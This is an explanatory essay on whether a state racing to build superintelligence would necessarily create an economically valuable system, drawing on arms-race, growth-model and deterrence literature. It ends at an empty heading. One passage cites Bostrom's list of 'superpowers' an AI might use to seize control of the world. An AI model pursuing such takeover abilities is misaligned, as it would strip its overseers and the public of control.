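# Would a government that builds superintelligence for strategic competition inevitably build an economically valuable system?

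## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

A superintelligence is an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on rivalry between states over such systems, and follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good had already written of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself (Business Today, *What is ‘super intelligence’?*). Superintelligence remains hypothetical, but since 2024 a number of American advisers and executives have urged the United States to build it before China does. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime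 effort that produced the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

A government that builds superintelligence for strategic competition wants to prevail over a rival. It may have no interest in better medicines or cheaper software. The question is whether the system it builds would be able to produce them anyway.

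Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a technology with immense strategic importance and little commercial use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms-control cases, describes the value of nuclear weapons as "purely military" and the economic incentives to develop them as weak, whereas AI has extreme military and economic value. That comparison concerns AI in general, so it does not settle whether a system that a state designed only for strategic competition would also be economically valuable.

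The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, because if strategic systems are bound to be economically useful, military programmes advance general AI whether or not anyone intends it. It also matters for arms control, because states can limit by treaty only what they can recognise, and a strategic project may or may not look different from a commercial one. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the economy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on halting dangerous AI development, warns that dangerous and benign AI activities may be hard to tell apart.

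### Competition and decisive advantage

Strategic competition is rivalry between states over relative power, by military, intelligence, diplomatic and economic means. Because the power is relative, a state can improve its position either by becoming stronger or by weakening its rival, and weakening a rival doesn't require the state to produce more of anything. A denial capability is an ability to stop a rival from acting, for example by disabling its computer systems.

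The most extreme outcome of strategic competition is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". How large a lead this takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, a system that could overwhelm a rival with no advanced AI might fail against a rival with plenty of it.

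The standard is very demanding. Mateusz observes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Katzke and Futerman, who use the narrower term "decisive military advantage", set two conditions for it. The new system must bring an abrupt leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it must undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. A state can still benefit considerably from AI without meeting either condition, for example by gaining more leverage in negotiations or better odds in a war that would still bring heavy losses.

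### Narrow, general and dual-use systems

A narrow system performs well in one domain but can't be applied to most others. Business Today gives the example of an AI that discovers a drug faster than human researchers but has little use outside its field. A general system can be applied to most cognitive tasks, including ones its builders didn't anticipate. Superintelligence, as defined above, is general, so a machine that outplayed every human at naval warfare but could do nothing else would be superhuman without being a superintelligence.

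The US government has recently blurred this vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as AI. A federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary software, and a federal "Super Intelligence" programme is not evidence that the government is pursuing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

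Two further terms describe how widely useful a technology is. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, but the civilian ones can be worth very little. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, spreads through most sectors and prompts further inventions in them, so its economic value is large almost by definition.

However, a general-purpose technology is not necessarily a decisive weapon, and its generality may even make it less likely to be one. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argue that if AI improves gradually and spreads across borders, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, a country can remain competitive without being at the frontier. Everyone would then grow richer and no one would "pull away". Inferring strategic decisiveness from economic importance, or the reverse,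 therefore requires a separate argument.

### Ability, permission and output

Calling a system "economically valuable" may mean that it has potential economic value, which is what it could add to civilian output if someone put it to civilian use. It may also mean that the government would allow such use. Or it may mean that civilian output would measurably rise, in which case the system has realised economic value, the amount it does add given who may use it and for what. People who disagree about the question often have different meanings in mind.

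A system's potential economic value can differ greatly from the value it realises. In the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a reader with the username diegocaleiro gave the example of a person who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only one, for personal use. The skill would be worth a fortune on the market, but the local economy does not grow because nobody else can draw on it. Similarly, if a defence ministry's system works only on military problems inside a sealed data centre, its potential value can be vast while its realised value is close to zero.

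Statisticians count government spending on staff and buildings as part of gross domestic product, so an expensive secret programme raises measured output while it is under way, whether or not the system ever works. Realised economic value excludes this spending and refers to what the finished system contributes to civilian production.

Permission to use the system does not guarantee a rise in output either, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool and some benefits never carry a price. But the question is about what a government would inevitably *build*, so it is primarily about potential value. A system's abilities are largely fixed when it is built. Who may use them is a separate decision, which a later government can reverse.

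### How strong is "inevitably"?

On the strongest reading, the claim is true by definition, so a superintelligence without potential economic value would be a contradiction. One coherent description of such a system would refute this version of the claim, even if no one could build it.

A more modest reading is that a strategically supreme but economically useless system is conceivable, but every workable method of producing the strategic abilities would also produce commercial ones. This claim depends on how abilities relate to one another and on how machines learn. A workable method for building a system that wins the strategic competition and can do little else would refute it, even if no government would choose to use that method.

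The most modest reading covers only present governments and methods. A strategic system without economic value may be feasible in principle, but the states that might try to build one would start from the general models that companies already sell, or would want the economic benefits too much to give them up. A new training technique or a more single-minded government could make this claim false.

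Mateusz draws a similar distinction about the race itself. The essay's "theoretical" thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Its "practical" thesis is that the United States can achieve this under current conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of a race tend to conflate the two, so evidence for the theoretical thesis appears to support the practical one. A claim of inevitability can easily overreach in a similar way. Today's leading models are useful both militarily and commercially, which is good evidence about present methods, much weaker evidence about every method that could work, and no evidence about what the definition requires.

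### What the definition settles

If a system is fully general, its potential economic value follows from the definition. Much civilian output depends on cognitive work such as engineering, medical research, programming, accounting and management. A system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks exceeds them at most of this work, so it could add to civilian output if anyone put it to that use. "Nearly all" allows for some gaps, but people do so many different cognitive tasks for pay that a system that failed at them would not fit the definition.

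The definition covers performance but not running costs, so it doesn't establish how much the system would be worth. High running costs would reduce its potential value without eliminating it. A system that needed a power station to draft a contract would not replace many lawyers, but it could still be worth running on problems that no human can solve at any price, such as finding a treatment for a disease that every research team has failed to treat.

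This result matters less than it may seem to, because a government that wants to prevail over a rival may not need a full superintelligence. Mateusz coins the term "DSA-AI" for any AI that would provide a decisive strategic advantage, regardless of how general it is. A system that was superhuman only at the tasks strategy requires might qualify, and the argument from the definition would not apply to it.

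Bostrom's own account allows for such uneven systems. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of a later chapter, notes that AI systems might have very different skill profiles. It lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity is listed separately, as a way to pay for the rest. A state already has tax revenue and an army, so it could plausibly do without economic productivity more easily than a lone AI could. But the summary also notes that some narrow skills can generate others. An AI that was good enough at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked, so a system that is narrow when training ends may not stay narrow.

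In 2014, readers of Bostrom disagreed about how far dominance depends on production. They were discussing an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader, diegocaleiro, thought this was too strict, since control over a small and well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that AI looked better suited to productive activity than to war, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than a productive firm was to start plundering the world. Neither had evidence beyond general plausibility. Still, serious readers of Bostrom have defended the possibility of a system that is strategically dominant but economically weak, and the definition of superintelligence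 does not rule it out.

A narrow system can still be economically valuable. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could together bring economic benefits similar to those of artificial general intelligence. A counterexample would have to be a system that is strong at what defeats a rival but weak at nearly everything civilians would pay for.

### Rivalry with the economics left out

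Governments rarely separate prevailing over a rival from enriching a country, although all of this assumes that the two goals are different. An American executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), links leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of an American lead, goes further in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), and treats economic growth as part of the military advantage. Once AI solves robotics, he expects fully automated labour, growth that might reach tens of percent a year, and factories that can produce drones by the billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also sees a diplomatic use for the benefits of powerful AI, which a coalition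 of democracies would share with other countries in return for their support.

If strategic competition includes economic rivalry of this kind, the answer is an easy yes, because a government that sets out to outproduce its rival is already trying to build an economically valuable system.

The informative test is the stricter case of a system that its builders optimise only for prevailing over rivals, giving civilian output no weight except where victory depends on it. No known programme fits this description exactly, but the motive is close to the one that Katzke and Futerman attribute to the case for racing, in which states act to secure their survival rather than to become prosperous. If even a government that does not want economic value cannot avoid producing it, then governments with mixed motives will not avoid it either. Showing that a single-minded government could avoid it would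 still leave open whether any actual government would.

The answer depends largely on how complete the victory has to be. Blinding a rival's satellites during a crisis requires a few abilities. Holding a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power with its own advanced AI probably requires many more, and the more abilities a system needs, the harder it is to avoid including commercially useful ones.

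## Do the abilities that win a strategic competition also make an economy grow?

Most abilities that win a strategic competition also make an economy grow. Advocates of a race for superintelligence expect it to invent weapons, find submarines, analyse intelligence, plan campaigns, run arms factories, improve AI and build an economy that no rival can match. Nearly all of this takes research, engineering, planning or industrial skills that civilian employers also pay for. The clearest exception may be victory by denial, such as hacking a rival's computers, which might take far fewer abilities.

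Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists tasks that would give an AI system significant power if it outperformed the best humans at them, including scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and "business/military/political strategy". Carlsmith drew up the list to identify dangerous systems rather than valuable ones, but a large company could have departments that do most of these tasks.

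Some writers define superintelligence in a way that already includes economically useful abilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a possible moratorium, defines it as AI that greatly exceeds humans in "virtually all economically relevant domains". Comparing abilities one by one is more informative because it also covers systems too narrow to meet that definition.

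The ability to design a weapon can be economically valuable even if the weapon itself is not. Airlines have no use for a hypersonic missile, but they depend on aerodynamics, materials science and control engineering, which are also needed to design one.

### Weapons research

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring both a decisive economic advantage and a decisive military one. Much of both would come from the same workforce of billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human scientists. He expects that if they worked on weapons, they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

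Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the value of such a lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with no clear advantage in numbers destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

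The coalition's lead included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. Inventing these takes electronics, optics, materials science and software engineering. An AI system that could do this work for an army could also do it for a maker of cars or medical scanners.

The products themselves vary more in civilian value. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives examples of advances that could upset military deterrence. One is denser batteries, which would keep drones in the air longer but would also improve electric cars. Another is radar-absorbing coatings, which have few civilian buyers, although the skill of designing new materials has many civilian uses.

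A state that wants a broad lead doesn't know in advance which sciences it will need. Pruet and colleagues point out that quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises. A government that left biology or mathematics out of its system to keep it purely military would risk missing the next such advance. Some weapons work is specialised enough to keep separate, since a detailed model of how a warhead detonates has little civilian use.

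The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom the paper quotes, think AI might slow science down if its good predictions keep researchers attached to flawed theories. That would hold back both military research and drug development, so this doubt doesn't weaken the link between strategic advantage and economic growth either.

### Finding submarines

Three NATO countries and Russia protect part of their nuclear forces by putting them on submarines that are hard to detect. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This is a thought experiment, and the paper does not forecast whether or when it will happen.

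One way to find submarines would be with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Superconducting detectors can pick up the small magnetic disturbances caused by a metal hull, but existing ones need intense cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make it more practical to spread detectors across an ocean. It could also lead to cheaper medical scanners and power cables that waste less electricity. An AI system's discovery of such a material would therefore have great civilian value, even if the system's builders only wanted to find submarines.

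Other parts of the task are much narrower. Researchers have long worked on AI that picks out a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise and combines it with other kinds of signal. Software that did only this might help geologists look for minerals, but it would not transform an economy. The economic value of the sensing route therefore depends on what limits detection. A narrow system could suffice if the sensors are already good enough and the analysis is poor, but if detection needs new physics or new materials, the state needs an AI that can do scientific research well.

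The military benefit is also less certain than the civilian one. Aschenbrenner expects improved sensors to locate even the quietest current submarines. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects hiding nuclear weapons to remain easier than finding them, and thinks rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike. If Weisiger is right, a better superconductor would still have civilian uses.

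### Intelligence and planning

Intelligence work consists largely of reading, translating, recognising patterns and forecasting, and insurers, banks and market researchers do these things too. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, expected AI to take over routine mental work "from diagnosing maintenance needs to exploiting imagery intelligence". They concluded that population size would matter less for military and economic capacity, because machines would replace some of the labour that both require.

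Planning may bring more abrupt advantages. Pruet and colleagues describe a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Many military operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. A planner whose horizon ends just before the bad outcome will fall into the trap. A side that can see slightly further can set traps that its opponent can't avoid, so a modest improvement in planning can suddenly open up new options.

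The standard example of such a trap is reorganising supplies, and civilian firms face the same problem when they move a warehouse or change suppliers. Planning further ahead would also help people who run ports, power grids and large construction projects. Skill at deceiving an opponent is worth less to an economy as a whole, because a trading firm that uses it to outwit other traders takes their profits without producing more.

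Weisiger doubts that superior planning would win many wars. Competent enemies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, but the Allies could have encircled the German army if their generals had reacted sooner. An AI system might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. This objection has much less force in civilian work such as railway scheduling, where no enemy is trying to defeat the plan. Planning ability may therefore be worth more to an economy than to an army.

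### Mass production of arms

A state that can't win quickly has to keep replacing what the enemy destroys. Weisiger expects this to remain true of armies that use advanced AI, since any system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. The rate of resupply would then limit what the AI could achieve. Daniels and Chang write that before the Industrial Revolution, military power depended mostly on how many men a state could field, and that afterwards any estimate of that power had to include the state's industry.

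AI could remove the shortage of workers that limits industry today. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Such an economy could build its own robot workers, so it could put most of its output into more machines and factories. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it ran around the clock.

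The calculation assumes AI that can do human mental work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or new technology. Binder expects growth to be slower at first because the machines that build power stations and robots will be scarce, with electricity generation taking about four years to double from today's level and another two to double again.

If economies double every year, a country two years ahead of its rival can produce four times as much, whether it makes weapons or other goods. Both require the same skills in construction, machining, assembly and supply chain management. An AI system that designed, built and staffed an artillery shell factory could do the same for a bakery, even though the factory itself can't make bread.

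Growth on this scale might not make people better off straight away. Binder measures physical output, not gross domestic product, and the fastest-growing version of the automated economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, with very little for consumers. A government preoccupied with war could keep the economy that way for years. But if the economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods to households.

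### Automated AI research

A state might concentrate on AI that improves AI, hoping that the improved system could then do everything else. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, draws on Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months, and the speed-up would shorten this to one or two months.

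AI research involves programming, mathematics, designing experiments and judging which results to pursue. Software companies already pay for all of these skills. The results would be valuable too, because a method that halves the computing power needed to train a military model would probably also halve it for a model that drafts contracts or designs drugs.

Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first group to reach one important level of ability will be the first to reach many. They also describe an exception, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. A government might ask an AI system that does AI research to build only spiky systems, but the system doing the research would still be a highly skilled programmer.

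### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The remaining route to strategic advantage is economic growth itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country that led in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced almost all of the world's output. The article presents its conclusions as speculative.

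Until now, large and small economies have tended to grow at similar percentage rates, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. AI might change this by letting a country turn output into additional labour, which produces more output and then more labour. The article models this process as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's initial output, t is time, and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is proportional to output, so a country twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

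Suppose that k is 0.01, with time measured in years, and that two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and about 2. In year 50 the larger economy's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only a limited period before natural resources or some other constraint slows growth.

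Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. The United States might reach that share alone if AI increased its share of world output the way the Industrial Revolution increased Britain's, which rose eightfold.

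The greatest source of doubt in the article is the spread of technology. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and they own most of the factories and employ most of the workers that the leader's AI would need to work with. American companies would want to sell to them. To outgrow the world, the government would have to block many of these sales, which would make the United States poorer than it could have been but increase its share of future world output. Most economists, according to the article, also don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

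Strategic and economic aims therefore conflict even here. A government that cared only about relative power would accept a smaller economy in return for a larger lead over its rivals. But it would give up only part of an economic boom, and it would need the remaining growth to win the competition.

A larger economy could also give a country better military technology. A topic list for Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of about that size for the result of the Gulf War. The comparison works only if the additional output comes from better technology, because a country that produces twice as much only by having twice as many people has no such lead.

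### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma gives the outgrowing argument a more detailed form. A decisive economic advantage, in this report, is an early lead in AI that feeds on itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- technology quality, or how capable each bloc's AI is;
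- deployment, or how widely the bloc uses AI in production;
- hardware capacity, or how much AI its computers and power supply can run.

The gaps affect one another. Better AI is easier to deploy widely, and wide deployment provides experience that improves the AI. Deployment also brings in income that pays for more hardware, which allows further deployment. But technology spreads and followers catch up, so each gap tends to shrink if nothing sustains it.

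A lead can grow even when AI does not improve itself. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the effect of deployment on technology, multiplied by the effect of technology on deployment, exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps close. In one of the report's examples, both effects are 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows.

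Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, incomes diverged more slowly, and the leader ended up about 30% richer on average. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included AI that accelerated its own improvement.

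These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from wide ranges, some of which were not based on data. The range for technological feedback runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means the technology gap widens by itself. About five-eighths of the draws therefore included self-improving AI from the start, and a more cautious range would have produced fewer extreme gaps.

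The model also assumes that strategic ability brings economic value, so it can't be used to show that it does. In the model, advanced AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, and firms can deploy it reliably. The model adds the reverse connection, from economic strength to lasting superiority. Two of its feedbacks require the AI to be in wide use, because one depends on experience from deployment and the other on income from production to pay for hardware. A government that kept its system out of wide use would lose both and would have to rely on AI that improved itself. To gain lasting superiority through economic strength, a state therefore needs its system to produce economic value, as well as be capable of producing it.

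### How much general ability would a pure strategist build?

Most of these routes require a mixture of general and purely military ability. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not as an estimate, shows how the mixture affects what a government builds. Let strategic performance be

S = G^a × M^(1−a)

where G is the effort spent on general ability, M is the effort spent on purely military ability, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much strategy depends on general ability. The two efforts add up to the budget, B.

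A pure strategist places no value on the economy and chooses G only to maximise S. Since M = B − G, this means maximising a ln G + (1 − a) ln(B − G). The maximum occurs where a/G = (1 − a)/(B − G), which simplifies to G = aB. The strategist therefore spends a share a of the budget on general ability in order to win.

A commercial developer might spend its entire budget on general ability. If a is 0.7 and the budgets are equal, this government builds 70% as much general ability as the company. If a is only 0.1 but the government has a hundred times the company's budget, it builds ten times as much. A large programme can therefore produce a great deal of general ability even when that is a small part of its work.

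A hundredfold advantage is not realistic at present. According to Pruet and colleagues, American private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The US Department of Defense's budget for all research, development and testing was about $140 billion. If *a* is 0.1 and the strategist's budget is no larger than a company's, the strategist would build at most a tenth of the company's general ability.

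The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The efforts are separable.** The model assumes that general effort adds nothing to military ability and that military effort adds nothing to general ability. If each unit of general effort also did the work of half a unit of military effort, the general share would double, from 10% to 20% when a is 0.1. If military training damaged general ability instead, the government would end up with less of it than the formula predicts.
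- **Returns are constant.** Ten times the effort brings ten times the ability. If ability grew only with the square root of effort, the rich government in the second example would build about 3.2 times the company's general ability, not ten times.
- **General ability is indispensable.** Because the formula multiplies G by M, performance is zero if G is zero. This assumes part of the answer. If military ability could fully replace general ability, so that S = aG + (1 − a)M, a strategist with a at 0.1 would spend everything on M and build no general ability at all, however large the budget.

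The last assumption matters most, and its plausibility depends on the route. It is most plausible for outgrowing a rival, where *a* is close to 1, and quite plausible for weapons research across many sciences. It is least plausible for tasks such as detecting a known type of signal. Nobody has measured *a* for any of these routes.

### From general ability to a large boon

A strategic system can need general ability to win and still add little to the economy, because its economic value depends on what civilians already have. In the example with equal budgets, the government's system is only 70% as capable as a company's commercial system. Releasing it would make little difference, since firms would prefer the commercial one. The government's system would greatly benefit the economy only if it were better or cheaper than the alternatives, or if there were no alternatives.

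The physical economy could limit the benefits too. A new drug needs trials and a new alloy needs a furnace, however quickly an AI system designs them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers a dramatic acceleration of progress, but expects comparable effects on economic growth only if AI overcomes physical resource constraints. It also notes doubts about whether AI can produce such rapid change at all. Binder is more optimistic, arguing that if humans still had to do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers.

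How much these limits matter depends on how the government plans to win. If it relied on better intelligence analysis, it could have a brilliant planner without building more factories. But if it tried to outproduce its rival, it would also have to build robots, power stations and factories, which would remove many of the physical limits on civilian growth.

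## Could a narrow system win the competition without being useful elsewhere?

A narrow system could probably win a limited contest without being useful elsewhere. Complete victory over a nuclear-armed rival is much harder, because the system would have to defeat every means of retaliation before the rival could adapt. Designing such a system would probably also require a more general system.

The case for a narrow system is that a state can gain relative power by weakening its rival, and disabling things can be far cheaper than making them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how former special forces operators inspected an American data centre and found a way to put the $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months for less than $30,000. The attack would need no AI and would have no civilian use.

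Economic strength, however, does not give a state control over a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war. A state that outgrew such a rival could face the same limit. To win completely, it would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, which is a form of denial.

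### Denial capabilities

In their report for the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris make denial a key objective of an American superintelligence project. The published version blacks out the description of the denial capabilities except for their purpose, which is to "stabilize the geostrategic environment". The project would also try to slow China's progress towards superintelligence. Until its leaders were confident they could control a broad superintelligence, it would prioritize the "narrowest possible tools" that could bring a lasting advantage over China.

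This preference is based on safety, since a weapon that carries out its instructions in unexpected ways is useless to its owner. Even so, the proposal comes close to the case that would show an economically valuable system isn't inevitable, in which a government builds for denial and avoids generality.

Harris and Harris don't expect the whole project to stay narrow. They write that its technology could have "tremendous economic value", and that AI differs from nuclear weapons because most of its power does not come from destruction. A narrow project would also be harder to fund. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the US government's discretionary budget, and thought a national project would cost significantly more than that each year. Since the government would struggle to pay for all of it, they suggest letting private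 investors profit from any models that the project could sell securely. A project that made only denial tools would have no such models. This is a good reason to expect present governments to build general systems, but it wouldn't apply to a government willing to pay the full cost itself.

Slowing a rival is also only part of winning. A state that delays its rival's AI programme by a year keeps its lead for another year, but it still needs an AI system of its own. In this plan, that system is a controlled superintelligence, which would be general.

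### The superweapon argument

A more ambitious argument is that AI could produce a superweapon, a single capability that leaves a rival unable to fight back. Nuclear weapons protect a state because no attacker can count on escaping retaliation. If an AI breakthrough removed the threat of retaliation, the state that had it could order every other country to stop its AI work. A temporary lead would become a strategic monopoly, in which one state holds the decisive technology and can stop others from acquiring it. None of these steps requires economic growth, and in principle the breakthrough could come from a narrow system.

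However, a state would need more abilities to keep a monopoly than to disable a rival's forces. One attack might disable the forces, but keeping the monopoly would mean watching laboratories and data centres around the world for years and working out what people there were hiding. Human analysts could do some of this work, but an AI system that did it for them would have many civilian uses, as other AI for intelligence work does.

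Mateusz doubts that a decisive advantage is achievable in practice. The essay's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. Despite their far superior technology, outsiders have not been able to impose their will there by morally acceptable means. The comparison with great powers is loose, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain on the island. Mateusz also points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. This is evidence about whether a government would use a superweapon, but a narrow system could be decisive even if its owner never dared to use it.

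Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a better test of what a narrow system could do. Mateusz notes that besides writing the code, the attackers needed several years of preparation, including gathering intelligence and creating the conditions for the code to work as intended. AI developers have much less training data for such preparation than for programming. China would also be a harder target than Iran because it has more and better-educated technical staff.

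AI models have become much better at hacking since the essay appeared, but an attacker still has to know what is inside a closed network and how its operators behave. A state's intelligence agencies could find this out, so the AI system could remain narrow. But the attack would then take as long as the agencies' work, and the rival could replace the targeted equipment in the meantime.

### Defeating every means of retaliation

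A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear strike. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani described three ways to defeat it:

- destroy the rival's entire arsenal at once;
- disable the networks that carry its launch orders;
- build missile defences that can stop whatever it launches.

Partial success is not enough. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

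Reliably destroying all of a rival's submarines and missile trucks requires near-certain success against each one. Suppose the rival has 100 of them, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each.

The chances of finding each weapon would not be independent if one method, such as hacking the system the rival uses to track its own forces, revealed every location. The attacker might then find everything or nothing. This makes hacking attractive for a narrow system, but the rival could protect its whole arsenal by fixing that one weakness.

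The other two routes are no easier. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can also add decoys, which are often cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. Launch orders are hard to block too, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

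The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the rival's real command network, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to rely on simulations based on limited knowledge of a secret system. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even if the system were right, it might still not bring victory, because leaders wouldn't trust it enough to act.

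The attacker may not need a general system to meet these requirements. Finding submarines, telling warheads from decoys and breaking into networks are separate tasks, and a state could build a narrow system for each. A narrow system would most plausibly be enough in a smaller contest, such as one against a rival without nuclear weapons.

### What game-playing systems proved

Games provide the clearest evidence that superhuman strategy can have little direct economic value. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and reached superhuman strength in all three within a day by playing against itself. AlphaStar, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, ranked above 99.8% of active human players at the video game StarCraft II. StarCraft II resembles war more closely than chess does, because players gather resources,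 scout and command armies without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. Yet AlphaStar could not have managed a warehouse or planned a real battle.

The methods were far more useful than the finished game-playing systems. DeepMind applied them to other problems by treating each one as a game. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, reduced the data needed for YouTube videos by about 4%. AlphaDev, another successor, found faster sorting routines that are now part of a standard programming library. Each new use required new training, so the economic value lay in the method and in the researchers who knew how to adapt it. Leading developers have since concentrated on general models that learn from text and code, and they sell the same models for many kinds of work.

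AlphaZero could practise in a perfect simulator because the rules of chess contain everything that matters in the game. A state that wanted an equivalent system for war would have to simulate its rival's submarines, computer networks and commanders, which the rival takes care to hide. Some military tasks, such as intercepting a missile with known characteristics, come close to being a closed game like chess, but a whole strategic competition does not.

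### An opponent that changes the rules

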